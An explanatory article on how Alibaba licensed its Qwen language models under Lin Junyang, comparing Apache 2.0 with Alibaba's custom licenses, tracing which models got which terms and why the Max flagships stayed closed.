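# Lin Junyang and the licensing of Qwen models: Apache 2.0, custom Qwen licenses and closed flagships

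## Who is Lin Junyang, and what do the Qwen licenses allow?

Qwen is a family of large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, that the Chinese technology company Alibaba has released since 2023. Lin Junyang, also known as Justin Lin, led the technical work on it until March 2026. According to The Next Web's *The man who built Qwen has a new lab*, he has a first degree in English literature and a master's in linguistics from Peking University, and he joined Alibaba's DAMO Academy in 2019, working on text generation for the shopping site Taobao before Qwen. In *Something is afoot in the land of Qwen*, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) described him as Qwen's lead researcher and as key to the release of its downloadable models from 2024 onwards. Lin resigned on 4 March 2026 with a post on X: "me stepping down. bye my beloved qwen." In August he announced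 Pragmatik Labs, a Shanghai company working on AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) for digital and physical settings. Its backers include the venture firms Gaorong Ventures and HSG, the technology company Tencent and a fund that the Shanghai government finances. A funding round in November valued the company at $5 billion, up from $2 billion in August, according to TechNode's *Ex-Qwen chief’s Pragmatik Labs raises funding at $5 billion valuation* (2026), which cites Bloomberg.

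In Lin's time, Alibaba released most of its downloadable Qwen models under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source license. It released some under licenses it wrote itself, and offered most of the largest models only through its apps and paid online service. Developers therefore need to check the license file that comes with a downloaded Qwen model to see what they may do with it.

### Open weights and open source

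A trained language model consists mostly of numbers, called weights, that determine its output for a given input. Setting these numbers through training is very expensive. Anyone with a copy of the weights can then run the model on their own machines or train it further on their own data, which is called fine-tuning.

Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small chat model that Qwen published in September 2024, is a typical download. The model has 3.09 billion parameters, and the package has eleven files totaling 5.8 gigabytes. Two large files hold the weights. The other files are small and contain the settings, the vocabulary the model uses to split up text, a description and the license. The package doesn't include the text Alibaba trained the model on or the training code.

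Those missing parts are why a downloadable model is not necessarily open source. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, has a separate definition for AI. To meet it, a developer must let people use, study, modify and share the system for any purpose without asking permission. The developer must also publish the training code and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. A license covers only the permissions, so it is not enough by itself to make a model open source under this definition.

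A Qwen model under Apache 2.0 can thus grant every permission the definition requires and still fall short of it. The European Open Source AI Index (2025) lists QwQ-32B, a Qwen reasoning model, as having an approved open-source license but found no datasheet describing its training data. In Stanford CRFM's *Alibaba Transparency Report*, Alibaba scored zero on a related question, whether a developer names the main sources of user data from its own products that go into training. Alibaba's custom licenses don't grant all the permissions the definition requires, because each obliges some users to ask first.

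Alibaba itself uses the terms "open weight" and "open source" loosely. Its *Why Open Weight?* has the narrower term in its title but ends by calling the company's releases "open-source models".

### The terms of the four licenses

The Apache Software Foundation, a non-profit that oversees many open-source projects, published Apache 2.0 in 2004 with ordinary software in mind. Alibaba Cloud is the licensor in the three custom Qwen licenses.

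| | Apache 2.0 | Tongyi Qianwen license (August 2023) | Qwen license (September 2024) | Qwen Research license (September 2024) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial use | Allowed | Allowed up to the user threshold | Allowed up to the user threshold | Only with a separate license |
| User threshold | None | Above 100 million monthly active users, ask Alibaba | Above 100 million monthly active users, ask Alibaba | None; every commercial user must ask |
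| Attribution | Keep existing notices | Keep Alibaba's copyright line in a "Notice" file | "Notice" file, plus "Built with Qwen" or "Improved using Qwen" on models made with Qwen | Same as the Qwen license |
| Using outputs to train other models | No restriction | Forbidden for other large language models | Allowed, with the label if the new model goes to others | Allowed for research or evaluation, with the same label |
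| Redistribution | Allowed, with a copy of the license and a note of changes | Allowed, on similar conditions | Allowed, on similar conditions | Allowed for research or evaluation only |
| Patents | Express patent license, which a user loses by suing over patents in the work | No separate patent license; an intellectual property suit over the model or its output ends all rights | Same as 2023 | Same as 2023 |
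| Governing law | None named | Chinese law, courts of Hangzhou | Chinese law, courts of Hangzhou | Chinese law, courts of Hangzhou |

Apache Software Foundation's *The Apache License, Version 2.0* (2004) applies the same terms to all users, regardless of their size or purpose. Alibaba Cloud's *Tongyi Qianwen License Agreement 2023* (2023), which covered the early Qwen models and later Qwen2-72B, is also free of charge and allows commercial use. However, a commercial user whose product or service has more than 100 million monthly active users must request a license from Alibaba. Until Alibaba grants one, this restriction applies: "You cannot exercise your rights under this Agreement without our express authorization."

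The clause is only two sentences long and leaves a good deal open. It contains no definition of commercial use. Nor does it tie the 100 million to the product that contains Qwen, so a messaging service of that size that put Qwen into a small side product could not be sure which count applied. There is no date for the count either, and a company that grew past the line would presumably have to ask at that point. Alibaba also left out a definition in Apache 2.0 under which companies under common control count as one legal entity. Whether a very large platform could run the model through a small subsidiary is unclear from the wording. (For Qwen3.8-Max, in August 2026, Alibaba chose a different test, a $50 million trigger, which eWeek's *Alibaba Releases Qwen3.8-27B Under Apache 2.0...* describes.)

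Alibaba Cloud's *Qwen License Agreement 2024* (2024), which covers Qwen2.5-72B, repeats the 2023 user threshold word for word except for capitalization. The important change is to the rule on training other models. In 2023 Alibaba forbade licensees to use the model or its output to improve any other large language model, except Tongyi Qianwen itself and models derived from it. Licensees therefore could not use distillation, the common practice of training one model on another's answers, to train a language model from a different family.

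The 2024 license replaces the ban with a labelling rule. A developer who uses Qwen or its outputs to create, train, fine-tune or improve an AI model, and then distributes that model or makes it available, must prominently display "Built with Qwen" or "Improved using Qwen" in the product documentation. This is considerably less restrictive for most developers. A laboratory that trained its own language model on Qwen's answers and kept it in-house would have breached the 2023 license, but under the 2024 license it would not even have to display the label. The new rule is broader in one respect, because it covers AI models of any kind, while the ban covered only large language models. For example, an image classifier trained with Qwen's help now needs the label if it is distributed or made available.

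Alibaba also reworded the conditions on redistribution. In 2023 they applied to anyone who reproduced and distributed copies. The 2024 wording also covers anyone who makes the model available as part of a product or service. On its face, this includes a company that keeps the weights on its own servers and sells access to the model, and that company would apparently have to give its customers a copy of the license.

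**The research license.** The Qwen Research license has the same date as the Qwen license, 19 September 2024, and much of the same text. It followed Alibaba Cloud's *Tongyi Qianwen RESEARCH LICENSE AGREEMENT* (2023), and Qwen (2024) applied the newer version to Qwen2.5-3B. It permits the same acts as the Qwen license, but only for non-commercial purposes, and it defines "Non-Commercial" as "for research or evaluation purposes only". A charity that ran a free advice chatbot on the model would struggle to meet that definition, even though it earned nothing from the service. A closing section requires users to get a separate license for any use to which Alibaba has not expressly agreed.

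**Redistribution.** Alibaba borrowed these terms from Apache 2.0, in places almost word for word. Under all four licenses, anyone who passes on a model must include a copy of the license and mark the files they changed. They may put their own terms on their modifications as long as they also comply with the original license. A derivative of a model under a custom license therefore remains subject to Alibaba's agreement, including the user threshold, even if the person who fine-tuned it would prefer to offer more generous terms.

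**Patents and lawsuits.** Under Apache 2.0, each contributor expressly licenses to users any of its patents that its own contribution necessarily infringes. Alibaba summarises this as a promise that contributors cannot later bring patent claims against compliant users. That is slightly broader than the license text, which does not cover a contributor's unrelated patents. A user who files a patent suit over the work loses the patent license but keeps the copyright license.

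The custom licenses have no patent section. Alibaba grants rights under its "intellectual property or other rights" in the model, which is broad enough to cover patents, but it penalizes lawsuits much more heavily than Apache 2.0 does. A licensee loses all its rights under the agreement if it sues anyone claiming that the model or its output infringes any intellectual property the licensee owns. If a newspaper publisher uses Qwen2.5-72B and then sues another company because text generated by Qwen copies its articles, the publisher's own license ends the day it files. Under Apache 2.0, a copyright suit like this would not affect the publisher's license.

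**Liability and termination.** Under the custom licenses, the user must defend and indemnify Alibaba against third-party claims arising from the user's use or distribution of the model. Apache 2.0 puts a comparable duty only on people who choose to offer their customers a warranty or similar cover. Alibaba may terminate a custom license for breach, and the user must then delete the model. The copyright license in Apache 2.0 is perpetual and irrevocable, which could matter when a model's license changes. *Update LICENSE*, a change by the contributor bluelike to one of Qwen's repositories on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, replaced Apache 2.0 with the Qwen license. Someone who had obtained the files before that change would have a fair argument that the Apache terms still applied to their copy.

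Chinese law governs disputes under the custom licenses, and the courts of Hangzhou, Alibaba's home city, have exclusive jurisdiction. Apache 2.0 names no law or court, so both depend on the ordinary rules of the country where a case is brought. For a small foreign company, the Hangzhou clause and the indemnity may well matter more than a user threshold it is unlikely to reach.

### Two companies with the same plan

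A start-up with 40,000 monthly users and a platform with 120 million each want to fine-tune a Qwen model, sell a service built on it and publish the fine-tuned weights. How much of this can each do without Alibaba's permission?

If the model is under Apache 2.0, both can do all of it. They can sell access to a model on their own servers without meeting any conditions, because the license's conditions apply to distributing copies. If they publish the weights, they must include the license, keep the existing notices and mark the files they changed. They may also use the model's answers to train an unrelated model, which needs no label.

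Under the Tongyi Qianwen license, the start-up can still carry out its whole plan. Its fine-tuned model is a derivative of Qwen, so it is exempt from the ban on improving other models. When the start-up publishes the weights, it must include a copy of Alibaba's license agreement and the "Notice" file, and it may not use the model's answers to improve a language model from another family. The platform must ask Alibaba for permission before it sells anything. Because the threshold clause suspends all of a licensee's rights, the platform also could not safely fine-tune the model for the paid service or publish the result. If it dropped the service and only did research, it would have a good case that the clause did not apply, but the license does not define commercial use, so it is unclear whether preparatory work on a future product would count.

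The platform's position is unchanged under the Qwen license. The start-up can still fine-tune, sell and publish, but it must now put "Built with Qwen" or "Improved using Qwen" in its documentation. It can now also train a model from another family on Qwen's answers, and must use the same label if it releases that model.

Under the Qwen Research license, neither company may sell the service, and there is no exception for the start-up's small size. Both may fine-tune the model for research or evaluation and publish the weights for others to use on the same terms. The start-up could test whether a fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B was good enough for its product, but it would need a separate license from Alibaba before launch.

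Developers can easily choose the wrong license when they release a model derived from Qwen. The group MadeAgents released a model derived from Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct under a Creative Commons license that permits commercial use. In *Model license*, Hugging Face user Nekuromento asked whether this conflicted with the original model's non-commercial license. MadeAgents replied that it did and corrected the license.

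## Which downloadable models got which license, and what reasons were given?

MadeAgents had started from one of only two sizes of the main Qwen2.5 language models that did not carry Apache 2.0. The other was the largest, the 72B. Alibaba drew the line in different places for different generations of Qwen:

| Release | Apache 2.0 | Custom license with the 100 million user threshold | Research license |
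|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5, early 2024 (selected models) | None | 7B, 72B | 1.8B, 32B, CodeQwen1.5-7B |
| Qwen2, June 2024 | 0.5B, 1.5B, 7B, 57B | 72B | None |
| Qwen2.5, September 2024 | 0.5B, 1.5B, 7B, 14B, 32B | 72B | 3B |
| QVQ-72B-Preview, December 2024 | For about a day | 72B | None |
| Qwen2.5-VL, January 2025 | 7B | 72B | 3B |
| Qwen3, April 2025 | All eight, from 0.6B to 235B | None | None |
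| Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, spring 2025 | None | None | 3B |

### Custom licenses and the switch of June 2024

Qwen-72B, the largest of the first Qwen models, got its Tongyi Qianwen label in Qwen's *Update README.md*, a change to the model's description page.

The next generation, Qwen1.5, had a confusing mixture of licenses. Qwen put the 72B model (Qwen, 2024) and the 7B under the Tongyi Qianwen license, so most businesses could use either. But Qwen's pages for the much smaller 1.8B model and for the 32B had a research-only label. CodeQwen1.5-7B, a coding model the same size as the general 7B, also had that label when the Hugging Face user mattm1005 (2024) raised the idea of a switch in *Regarding adopting an apache 2.0 license?*.

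For the 1.8B model, Qwen's GitHub page stated that users did not need to submit a request for commercial use, but the license file allowed only non-commercial use. computerdarren asked in *License clarity, please* which was right. A member of the Qwen team replied that the license file applied, that it ruled out commercial use, and that anyone who needed a commercial license should contact the team. The team was therefore offering separate licenses for a small model before Qwen2.5-3B existed.

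On 7 June 2024 the team put four Qwen2 models under Apache 2.0 and kept the old license for the 72B, according to the announcement quoted by Willison (2024) in *Qwen2-VL*. The largest of the four, Qwen2-57B-A14B, is a "mixture-of-experts" model, which uses only some of its parameters (here 14 billion of 57 billion) for each word or word fragment it processes. It therefore needs less computation than its total size suggests.

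The team said it switched to Apache 2.0 because it believed greater openness would speed up applications and commercial use of Qwen2 around the world, according to The Decoder's *Alibaba's Qwen2 sets new standards for open source language models*. It does not seem to have explained why it didn't apply the same reasoning to the 72B models. When migtissera asked about the discrepancy in *Licence?*, a team member confirmed that only the models under 72B had moved to Apache 2.0 and closed the discussion.

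The switch did not apply to older models either. In the thread *Relicense to Apache-2.0?*, ethanc8 asked the team to relicense them too, partly because Qwen2 had no 32B model and some people needed one. The thread has no reply. Businesses got a 32B language model under Apache 2.0 that September, with Qwen2.5.

### The 3B and 72B exceptions

Qwen2.5 came in seven sizes. In its announcement, Qwen wrote that users were particularly interested in 10B to 30B models for production and 3B models for mobile applications. To meet that demand, it added 14B and 32B models under an Apache license and a 3B model under a research license. A developer could build a paid service on the 32B without asking permission, but needed a separate agreement to use the 3B in a paid phone app.

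Size alone therefore does not explain the pattern. Restrictions were not limited to the best models either, since the 32B beat the restricted 3B by a wide margin in Qwen's own tests. On MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, the chat version of the 32B scored 83.1 and the 3B's scored 65.9.

The research license on the 3B was probably not an oversight. The model's page first had the label of the ordinary Tongyi Qianwen license, which would have allowed most commercial use. A team member with the username jklj077 changed the label to the research version in *Update README.md*, and later renamed it "qwen-research" to match the new license. The first label may have been left over from a template, but somebody looked at this model's license at least twice around its release and settled on the stricter one.

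An outside developer, ehartford, later proposed changing the 3B model's license to Apache 2.0 and prepared the edit. Three months after that, Qwen still listed it under the research license.

The same split reappeared in January 2025 in Qwen2.5-VL, a family of models that take images as well as text, according to DeepLearning.AI's *Alibaba’s Answer to DeepSeek*. The three licenses left users unsure which terms applied. In *Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct License?*, the user radames listed the three license links and asked how to request commercial permission. In *Licensing of Qwen2.5-VL*, the user goodev had noticed that the GitHub code was under Apache 2.0 while the 3B weights were under the research license, and asked whether this was intentional.

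### The QVQ-72B-Preview change

QVQ-72B-Preview, an experimental model for reasoning about images, appeared on Hugging Face on 24 December 2024 with an Apache 2.0 license file. Willison (2024) described it as Apache-licensed that day in *Trying out QvQ*. Just after midnight UTC on 25 December, the user bluelike replaced the file with the Qwen license, and Willison corrected his post.

Willison thought the team was correcting a mistake, not changing its policy. The settings at the top of the model's description page gave the license as "qwen", which did not match the Apache file. Earlier edits to that page had also linked to the license of Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct. The repository for QwQ, a text-only reasoning model the team had released in November, gave the license as Apache 2.0 in both places, and that license did not change.

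The Apache file was most likely uploaded by mistake. It already had Alibaba Cloud's name and the year filled in, so someone could easily have copied it from another Qwen release. Its replacement gave QVQ a custom license, like all the other 72B models. The description page also didn't have the Apache label to begin with, as it presumably would have if Alibaba had meant to release the model freely and then changed its mind overnight.

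### Qwen3 and later models

Both exceptions disappeared in April 2025. Willison (2025) reported in *Qwen 3 offers a case study* that all eight of the first Qwen3 models carried Apache 2.0. The largest was Qwen3-235B-A22B, a mixture-of-experts model with more than three times as many parameters as the restricted 72B. The release had no 3B model, but it included a 4B that Alibaba recommended for phones.

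The new models also made the old restrictions much less important. According to the announcement, as quoted by Willison, the base version of Qwen3-1.7B performed as well as that of Qwen2.5-3B, and the base version of Qwen3-32B as well as that of Qwen2.5-72B. (A base model has not yet had the extra training that turns it into a chatbot.) A phone developer who could not use the old 3B model commercially could now use a smaller model of about the same quality without asking Alibaba.

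Alibaba did not drop the research license with Qwen3. Days later, the team released Qwen2.5-Omni-3B for research use only, according to VentureBeat's *Qwen swings for a double with 2.5-Omni-3B model*. The model, which handles text, images, audio and video, belonged to the previous generation, so it may have followed that generation's rules.

Later releases were licensed more consistently. Willison found that all of Qwen's July 2025 models, at least six, were under Apache 2.0. According to a Hugging Face discussion, *license_link points to a missing LICENSE file (404)*, the GitHub repositories for Qwen3-VL (the next family of image models) and the later Qwen3.6 contain the full Apache text. A GitHub license does not settle the terms of the weights, as goodev's question about Qwen2.5-VL shows, but the discussion also cites a statement in the main Qwen3 repository that all the open-weight models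 there are under Apache 2.0.

Qwen3.5 was the last family the team released before Lin resigned. Willison described its models as open-weight, a term that fits any of the licenses. There is no sign that Alibaba returned to a custom license for it.

### What Lin and Alibaba said

Lin made his fullest known statement about licensing in *The Future of Qwen*, a talk at the AI Engineer World's Fair, a developer conference, in June 2025. "We try to use Apache 2.0 for most models," he said (Lin, 2025). He told the audience that they could use and change the models in their businesses without asking permission, and that he hoped this would help them create good applications.

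Earlier in the talk, Lin gave some reasons for releasing models openly at all. He said that developers' feedback helped the team improve the models, and that contact with the open-source community encouraged the team to build more. He also defended the large number of sizes, saying that each, even the 0.6B, had many users.

Lin's words "try" and "most" allowed for exceptions, but he did not name or explain them. He does not appear to have explained them publicly elsewhere on X, on the AI podcast ThursdAI, on Reddit or in replies on Hugging Face. The closest he came was a post on X, quoted by VentureBeat, saying that many users had hoped for a smaller Omni model than the existing one "for deployment". That explains why the team built Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, but it makes the license more puzzling, since companies could not deploy the model in a product without a further agreement.

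It is unclear whether Lin decided which license each model got. His Hugging Face account, JustinLin610, created the license files for at least four Qwen1.5 models, including the research-only 1.8B. For Qwen2-72B, Lin's account made a first upload on 22 May, and another account, jklj077, changed the license file on 31 May (Qwen, 2024). On 18 September, jklj077 also uploaded the license files for both Qwen2.5 exceptions, the 3B (Qwen, 2024) and the 72B (Qwen, 2024). These records show little about who decided, because a person can upload a file on someone else's instructions.

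Zhou Jingren, who was senior to Lin, may have chosen the licenses. He was chief technology officer of Alibaba Cloud and head of Tongyi Lab, which develops Qwen. Pandaily's *The Mind Behind Qwen3*, an English version of an April 2025 interview by the Chinese outlet LatePost, calls him the main decision-maker for Alibaba's open-source models. Zhou told LatePost that each release involved weighing developers' different needs for cost and capability, including which sizes to offer, but he did not discuss individual licenses.

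Zhou gave two reasons for opening models. He expected models to become a basic input for businesses, as computing and storage already were, and thought open releases would spread them faster. He also thought that outside developers would improve the technology, and that companies would readily try a free model and report back on how it worked. When LatePost asked whether Alibaba might lose the chance to sell closed models, Zhou replied that staying closed was the greater risk, because open technology would at least catch up.

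He also said that Alibaba's cloud and its models had equal priority and could not be separated. When Qwen2 came out, he had told Alibaba's news site that the company hoped "to build the most open cloud in the AI era". These remarks suggest a commercial reason for free models, though Zhou did not state it. A company that adopts a free model still needs computers to run it on, and Alibaba rents those out.

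In *Why Open Weight?*, Alibaba presents openness mainly as a public benefit. Most small organizations can't afford to train a model with more than 100 billion parameters, and published weights save them that cost. Researchers can inspect the models, and a hospital can train one on its own records without sending those records to an outside service. Alibaba adds that some uses need small models for devices with little storage or computing power.

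These arguments don't justify the exceptions. The one about small devices applies directly to the 3B model, and the one about training costs is stronger for a 72B model than for a 7B model.

In the thread *Why a proprietary license?*, Regrin asked why the 3B had a proprietary license when larger models had a free one. Another user there proposed Apache 2.0 and offered to help with the change. In a separate thread, *License*, mrfakename asked whether the team planned to switch to an open-source license. The Qwen team did not reply in either thread, although its members had answered earlier questions about which license applied to a model. When it announced Qwen2.5, Alibaba Cloud mentioned the two exceptions in a single sentence and gave no reason for them.

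### Was the 72B restricted to protect cloud revenue?

One plausible guess is that Alibaba did not want to give away its strongest downloadable model to companies that might otherwise have paid for its cloud service. DeepLearning.AI's *More, Better Open Source Options* noted that some companies use restrictive licenses to steer developers towards their paid services, but it did not accuse Alibaba of this and praised Qwen for keeping most of its models open. A user in mrfakename's thread found the restriction on the 72B model understandable because it was stronger than Meta's rival Llama models.

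The license terms only partly fit this guess. A start-up could run Qwen2.5-72B on a competitor's cloud and pay Alibaba nothing, and so could a fairly large company if its product stayed under the user threshold. Alibaba kept the right to negotiate with a few very large platforms. Those could be valuable customers, but the clause did little to protect ordinary cloud sales.

Those platforms also had a good free alternative in Qwen2.5-32B. In Qwen's tests, the chat version of the 32B matched the 72B on the mathematics test MATH, at 83.1, and beat it on the programming test HumanEval, by 88.4 to 86.6. The 72B did better on several other tests, including Arena-Hard, which compares chatbots' answers to difficult requests (81.2 against 74.5). A large platform that wanted the best quality had some reason to negotiate for the 72B, but the 32B offered most of that quality.

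When Qwen2.5 launched, Alibaba was also already selling closed flagship models, Qwen-Plus and Qwen-Turbo, which were available only through its cloud. If these brought in the revenue, the license on the 72B gave that revenue at most secondary protection. This could also explain why Alibaba was willing to release the 235B Qwen3 model under Apache 2.0 a few months after introducing the closed Qwen2.5-Max. That explanation is a guess based on the timing, and nobody at Alibaba is known to have confirmed it.

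The best evidence for a commercial motive is from August 2026, after Lin had left, when Alibaba set out to charge the largest business users of a new open-weight model, according to The Next Web's *Alibaba wants to charge the biggest users of its ‘open’ AI model*. By then the company clearly saw large users of free weights as a source of income, but it is less certain that it already did when it wrote the 2023 threshold.

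### Was the 3B reserved for paid deals?

The usual guess about the 3B is that Alibaba hoped to sell licenses to phone makers and app developers. The terms fit this guess better than the theory about the 72B. Every commercial user of the 3B, however small, had to request a license, and Qwen had identified mobile applications as the market for this size. The team had also invited requests for commercial use of its research-only 1.8B model a generation earlier.

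The 3B was probably worth paying for, too. Phones have limited memory, so the Apache-licensed 7B was too large for many of them, and the 1.5B was clearly weaker than the 3B. On GSM8K, a test of school mathematics problems, the chat version of the 3B scored 86.7, compared with 73.2 for the 1.5B. In mrfakename's thread, the same user who accepted the restriction on the 72B wondered whether the 3B was useful for phones but not quite ready for a normal license. It seems unlikely that the model wasn't ready, because Alibaba Cloud's announcement singled it out as a prime example of how good small models had become.

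But the theory doesn't explain why Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, which was aimed at desktop and laptop computers, had the same restriction. Seven months after Qwen2.5, Alibaba also gave away Qwen3-4B, which Zhou recommended for phones. It probably wouldn't have done that if licensing phone-sized models had been a profitable business. No company is publicly known to have bought a license for Qwen2.5-3B. Perhaps the deals never came, or Alibaba decided that wide use was worth more than license fees.

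For some of the exceptions, the team may have kept the license of the language model each was built on. Lin said that the 7B Omni model was based on a 7B language model, and the smaller Omni model was presumably based on a 3B. The licenses of the Qwen2.5-VL models likewise match those of the Qwen2.5 language models of the same size. Alibaba owned both and could have chosen different terms, but keeping the old ones would have been simpler. This would explain the later 3B models but not the first, whose license label jklj077 had deliberately changed.

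## Which flagship models were withheld, and what did Lin and Alibaba say about it?

Alibaba withheld the weights of Qwen2.5-Max and most of its successors, so outsiders could use these models only through online services. It was less strict with Qwen2.5-3B, a less capable model. Anyone could download and experiment with it, but companies needed a further agreement to sell products built on it.

A custom license limits what people may do with their copy of a model, whereas users of a closed model have no copy. They send their text to Alibaba's servers, usually pay by the amount of text, and depend on Alibaba to keep the model running. According to its documentation, Alibaba Cloud typically maintains a dated version of a commercial model for only one month after releasing the next one. By contrast, a company that downloaded Qwen2.5-72B in 2024 can keep running that exact model for as long as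 it likes.

Qwen2-VL-72B, a model that takes images as well as text, was closed at first. Alibaba published its weights in September 2024, around the launch of Qwen2.5, according to the ThursdAI episode *Qwen 2.5 new OSS king LLM, MSFT new MoE, Nous Research's Forge*. Like the other 72B models, it had a custom license, so the largest platforms still needed Alibaba's permission. Lin, a guest on that episode, said the team did not have enough GPUs, the chips used for training, but had made the 14B and 32B models anyway because so many people had asked for them.

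Requests did not have the same effect on the Max models. Alibaba has published the weights of only one of those listed here:

| Model | Launch | Was Lin still at Alibaba? | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Max | January 2025 | Yes | Promised under Apache 2.0, never published |
| QwQ-Max-Preview | February 2025 | Yes | Promised for the final QwQ-Max, never published |
| Qwen3-Max | September 2025 | Yes | Closed |
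| Qwen3-Max-Thinking | January 2026 | Yes | Closed |
| Qwen3.6-Max-Preview | April 2026 | No | Closed |
| Qwen3.7-Max | Mid-2026 | No | Closed |
| Qwen3.8-Max | August 2026 | No | Text-only version published under a custom license |
| Qwen4-Max | November 2026 | No | Closed |

### The Max models of Lin's time

Soon after Qwen2.5-Max came out, the Hugging Face user quantflex, in *Request to Release Qwen2.5-Max as Open Source Model*, asked the team to publish the weights. The user argued that without the weights, fewer people would adopt the model and researchers could not build on it. The request still had no reply in March 2025.

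Qwen3-Max followed in September. It had 1 trillion parameters, more than four times as many as the largest model in the first Qwen3 release, and Alibaba trained it on 36 trillion tokens (words or fragments of words), according to DeepLearning.AI's *Alibaba expands Qwen3 family with 1 trillion parameter Max*. Alibaba kept this model, its largest language model, closed, but at about the same time it released two open-weight families, Qwen3-VL for images and video and Qwen3-Omni, which also handles audio. Qwen3-Max-Thinking, a version that reasons at length before it answers, was closed too.

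### The promise to release QwQ-Max

In February 2025 the Qwen team announced QwQ-Max-Preview, a reasoning model built on Qwen2.5-Max, and said it planned to release both QwQ-Max and Qwen2.5-Max under Apache 2.0 soon. If it had, platforms of any size could have run Alibaba's best models without asking permission, while those above a certain number of users would still have needed permission to run Qwen2.5-72B.

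The new model, QwQ-Max-Preview, wrote nearly all of the announcement, which a line at the top described as "a blog created by QwQ-Max-Preview". Staff appear to have written only that line and a few labels. Someone asked the model for an introduction and a section on future plans, then published its answers with the reasoning it generated before each one.

The model's reasoning before the introduction lists the points it had been given, including future updates and an open-source release under Apache 2.0. According to its reasoning before the section on plans, staff wanted to mention the release of QwQ-Max, a Qwen Chat app and smaller reasoning models such as QwQ-32B. The promise about QwQ-Max therefore almost certainly came from staff.

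The promise about Qwen2.5-Max is less certain. In the reasoning, Qwen2.5-Max appears only as the model that QwQ-Max-Preview was built on, but the promise to release it appears twice in the finished text. The model may have added this itself, as it seems to have done with some of the app's features. But the announcement does not include the original instructions, so staff may well have asked for it. Either way, Qwen published the text on its official blog, so readers had good reason to treat both promises as the company's own.

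Alibaba released QwQ-32B under Apache 2.0, as planned, but did not release the weights of QwQ-Max and Qwen2.5-Max. The best evidence is the description page for the downloadable version of Qwen3.8-Max, where Qwen wrote in August 2026 that it had never openly released a Max-class model before. Qwen did not mention the 2025 promise on that page.

The team may have dropped the plan because Qwen3 arrived only two months later and they preferred to publish a new 235B model rather than prepare an older one for release. This is a guess, and it doesn't explain why Alibaba still withheld the Qwen2.5-Max weights after Qwen3-Max had replaced that model, when it would have lost little by publishing them.

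### Reasons for keeping the Max models closed

Alibaba Cloud came closest to giving a reason in its customer documentation, where it said that its commercial models "offer the latest capabilities and improvements" compared with the open-source versions, and called Qwen-Max the best-performing model in the series. This is a reason for customers to pay for Qwen-Max. It also suggests a reason to keep the weights private, because other hosting companies could otherwise sell the same model for less, but Alibaba Cloud did not make that argument.

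When Lin spoke about openness at the AI Engineer World's Fair in June 2025, he explained why the team published models, but not why it held some back. Two months earlier, Zhou Jingren had called staying closed the greater risk, although Alibaba was selling Qwen2.5-Max as a closed model at the time. Zhou may have been thinking of the Qwen range as a whole, which was mostly open.

When Alibaba launched Qwen3.5 in February 2026, Lin did explain how Qwen3.5-Plus, which the company sold access to, was related to Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, which it had published. He said Qwen3.5-Plus was a hosted version of the 397B model with built-in tools and a longer context, which let it take in more text at once. A company could therefore run the same underlying model on its own machines, without the extras, if it had room for a download that Willison put at 807 gigabytes.

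Lin's explanation means that a paid Qwen model may be downloadable under a different name. But Qwen3-Max had no downloadable counterpart.

### Lin's departure and Alibaba's promise

Lin resigned on 4 March 2026, two days after the team published the four smallest Qwen3.5 models. Willison suspected that he resigned over a reorganization that put a researcher hired from Google's Gemini team in charge of Qwen, but said he had not confirmed this. Several team members told 36Kr, a Chinese technology site that Willison quoted, that Lin's leadership had been central to their results, given that they had far fewer resources than competitors.

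None of this shows that Lin left because of a dispute over licenses or closed models. Others also resigned, including Binyuan Hui, who led the coding models, and Bowen Yu, who led research on the further training of base models. The departures raised doubts about whether the team could go on as before. Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming (Eddie Wu), spoke to staff at an emergency meeting the same day. Lin then wrote to his former colleagues on WeChat that they should "continue as originally planned".

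Wu promised that Alibaba would keep its open-source strategy. Under that strategy, Alibaba had published most Qwen models but kept its Max models closed, so Wu could keep his promise without releasing a Max model. The promise also did not commit Alibaba to using Apache 2.0 for the models it published.

### Was a closed flagship new in 2026?

Alibaba released Qwen3.6-Max-Preview on 20 April 2026, only through its cloud. Qwen2.5-Max was already closed in January 2025, so Doolpa's *Alibaba Releases Qwen3.6-Max-Preview* (2026) is wrong to call the 2026 model the first new Qwen flagship released with closed weights.

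Seven months earlier, Open Source For You's *Alibaba’s Qwen3-Max Hits 1 Trillion Parameters But Drops Open Source Access* (2025) had made a similar mistake, describing Qwen3-Max as a departure from the team's open-source tradition. Stan's *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* (November 2026) contrasted the new model with "earlier Qwen flagships", although only one earlier Max model had downloadable weights. The confusion is understandable because the largest models in the first Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 releases were both open, and people reasonably thought of them as flagships too.

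Alibaba did become less open with its larger models in the spring of 2026, though. The largest Qwen3.5 model that people could download had 397 billion parameters, while the largest Qwen3.6 model had 35 billion. Alibaba also kept Qwen3.6-Plus closed, whereas Qwen3.5-Plus had been a hosted version of an open model. DeepLearning.AI's *Qwen3.7-Max Adds Speed and Power* described the next closed flagship as part of a shift from open to closed models, and noted that Alibaba had begun charging for access to its coding tool Qwen Code. Qwen's list of open releases in the series includes no Qwen3.7 model and nothing from between 22 April and 12 August.

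These releases all came after Lin left. He may have worked on some of the models before March, but there is no evidence that he had any part in the decision to keep them closed. The timing also doesn't prove that his departure caused the change.

### The release of Qwen3.8-Max

Alibaba then released the weights of a Max model for the first time. Zhang (2026) reported in *Alibaba, MiniMax to open-source new AI models, lowering costs for global developers* that Alibaba launched Qwen3.8-Max on 3 August and said the weights would follow a week later. It released them on 12 August as Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B. The model has 2.4 trillion parameters and uses 95 billion of them for each token.

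Alibaba was releasing a current model, not one it no longer needed. In Qwen's tests, Qwen3.8-Max scored 56.6 on the software engineering benchmark DeepSWE, compared with 21.6 for the closed Qwen3.7-Max. Lv (2026), in *Alibaba Will Make Max AI Model Open Source for First Time*, linked the release to the success of DeepSeek and other Chinese companies with open models. Moonshot AI, another Chinese competitor, had also published the weights of its large Kimi K3 model in July.

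The download lacks some features of the paid service. It accepts only text, while the hosted Qwen3.8-Max also accepts images, and users cannot switch off its reasoning mode to get quicker answers. By default it takes about 262,000 tokens of text at once, which users can extend to about a million, the default on Alibaba's service. Lin had described the extras in Qwen3.5-Plus as a longer context and tools, without mentioning image input.

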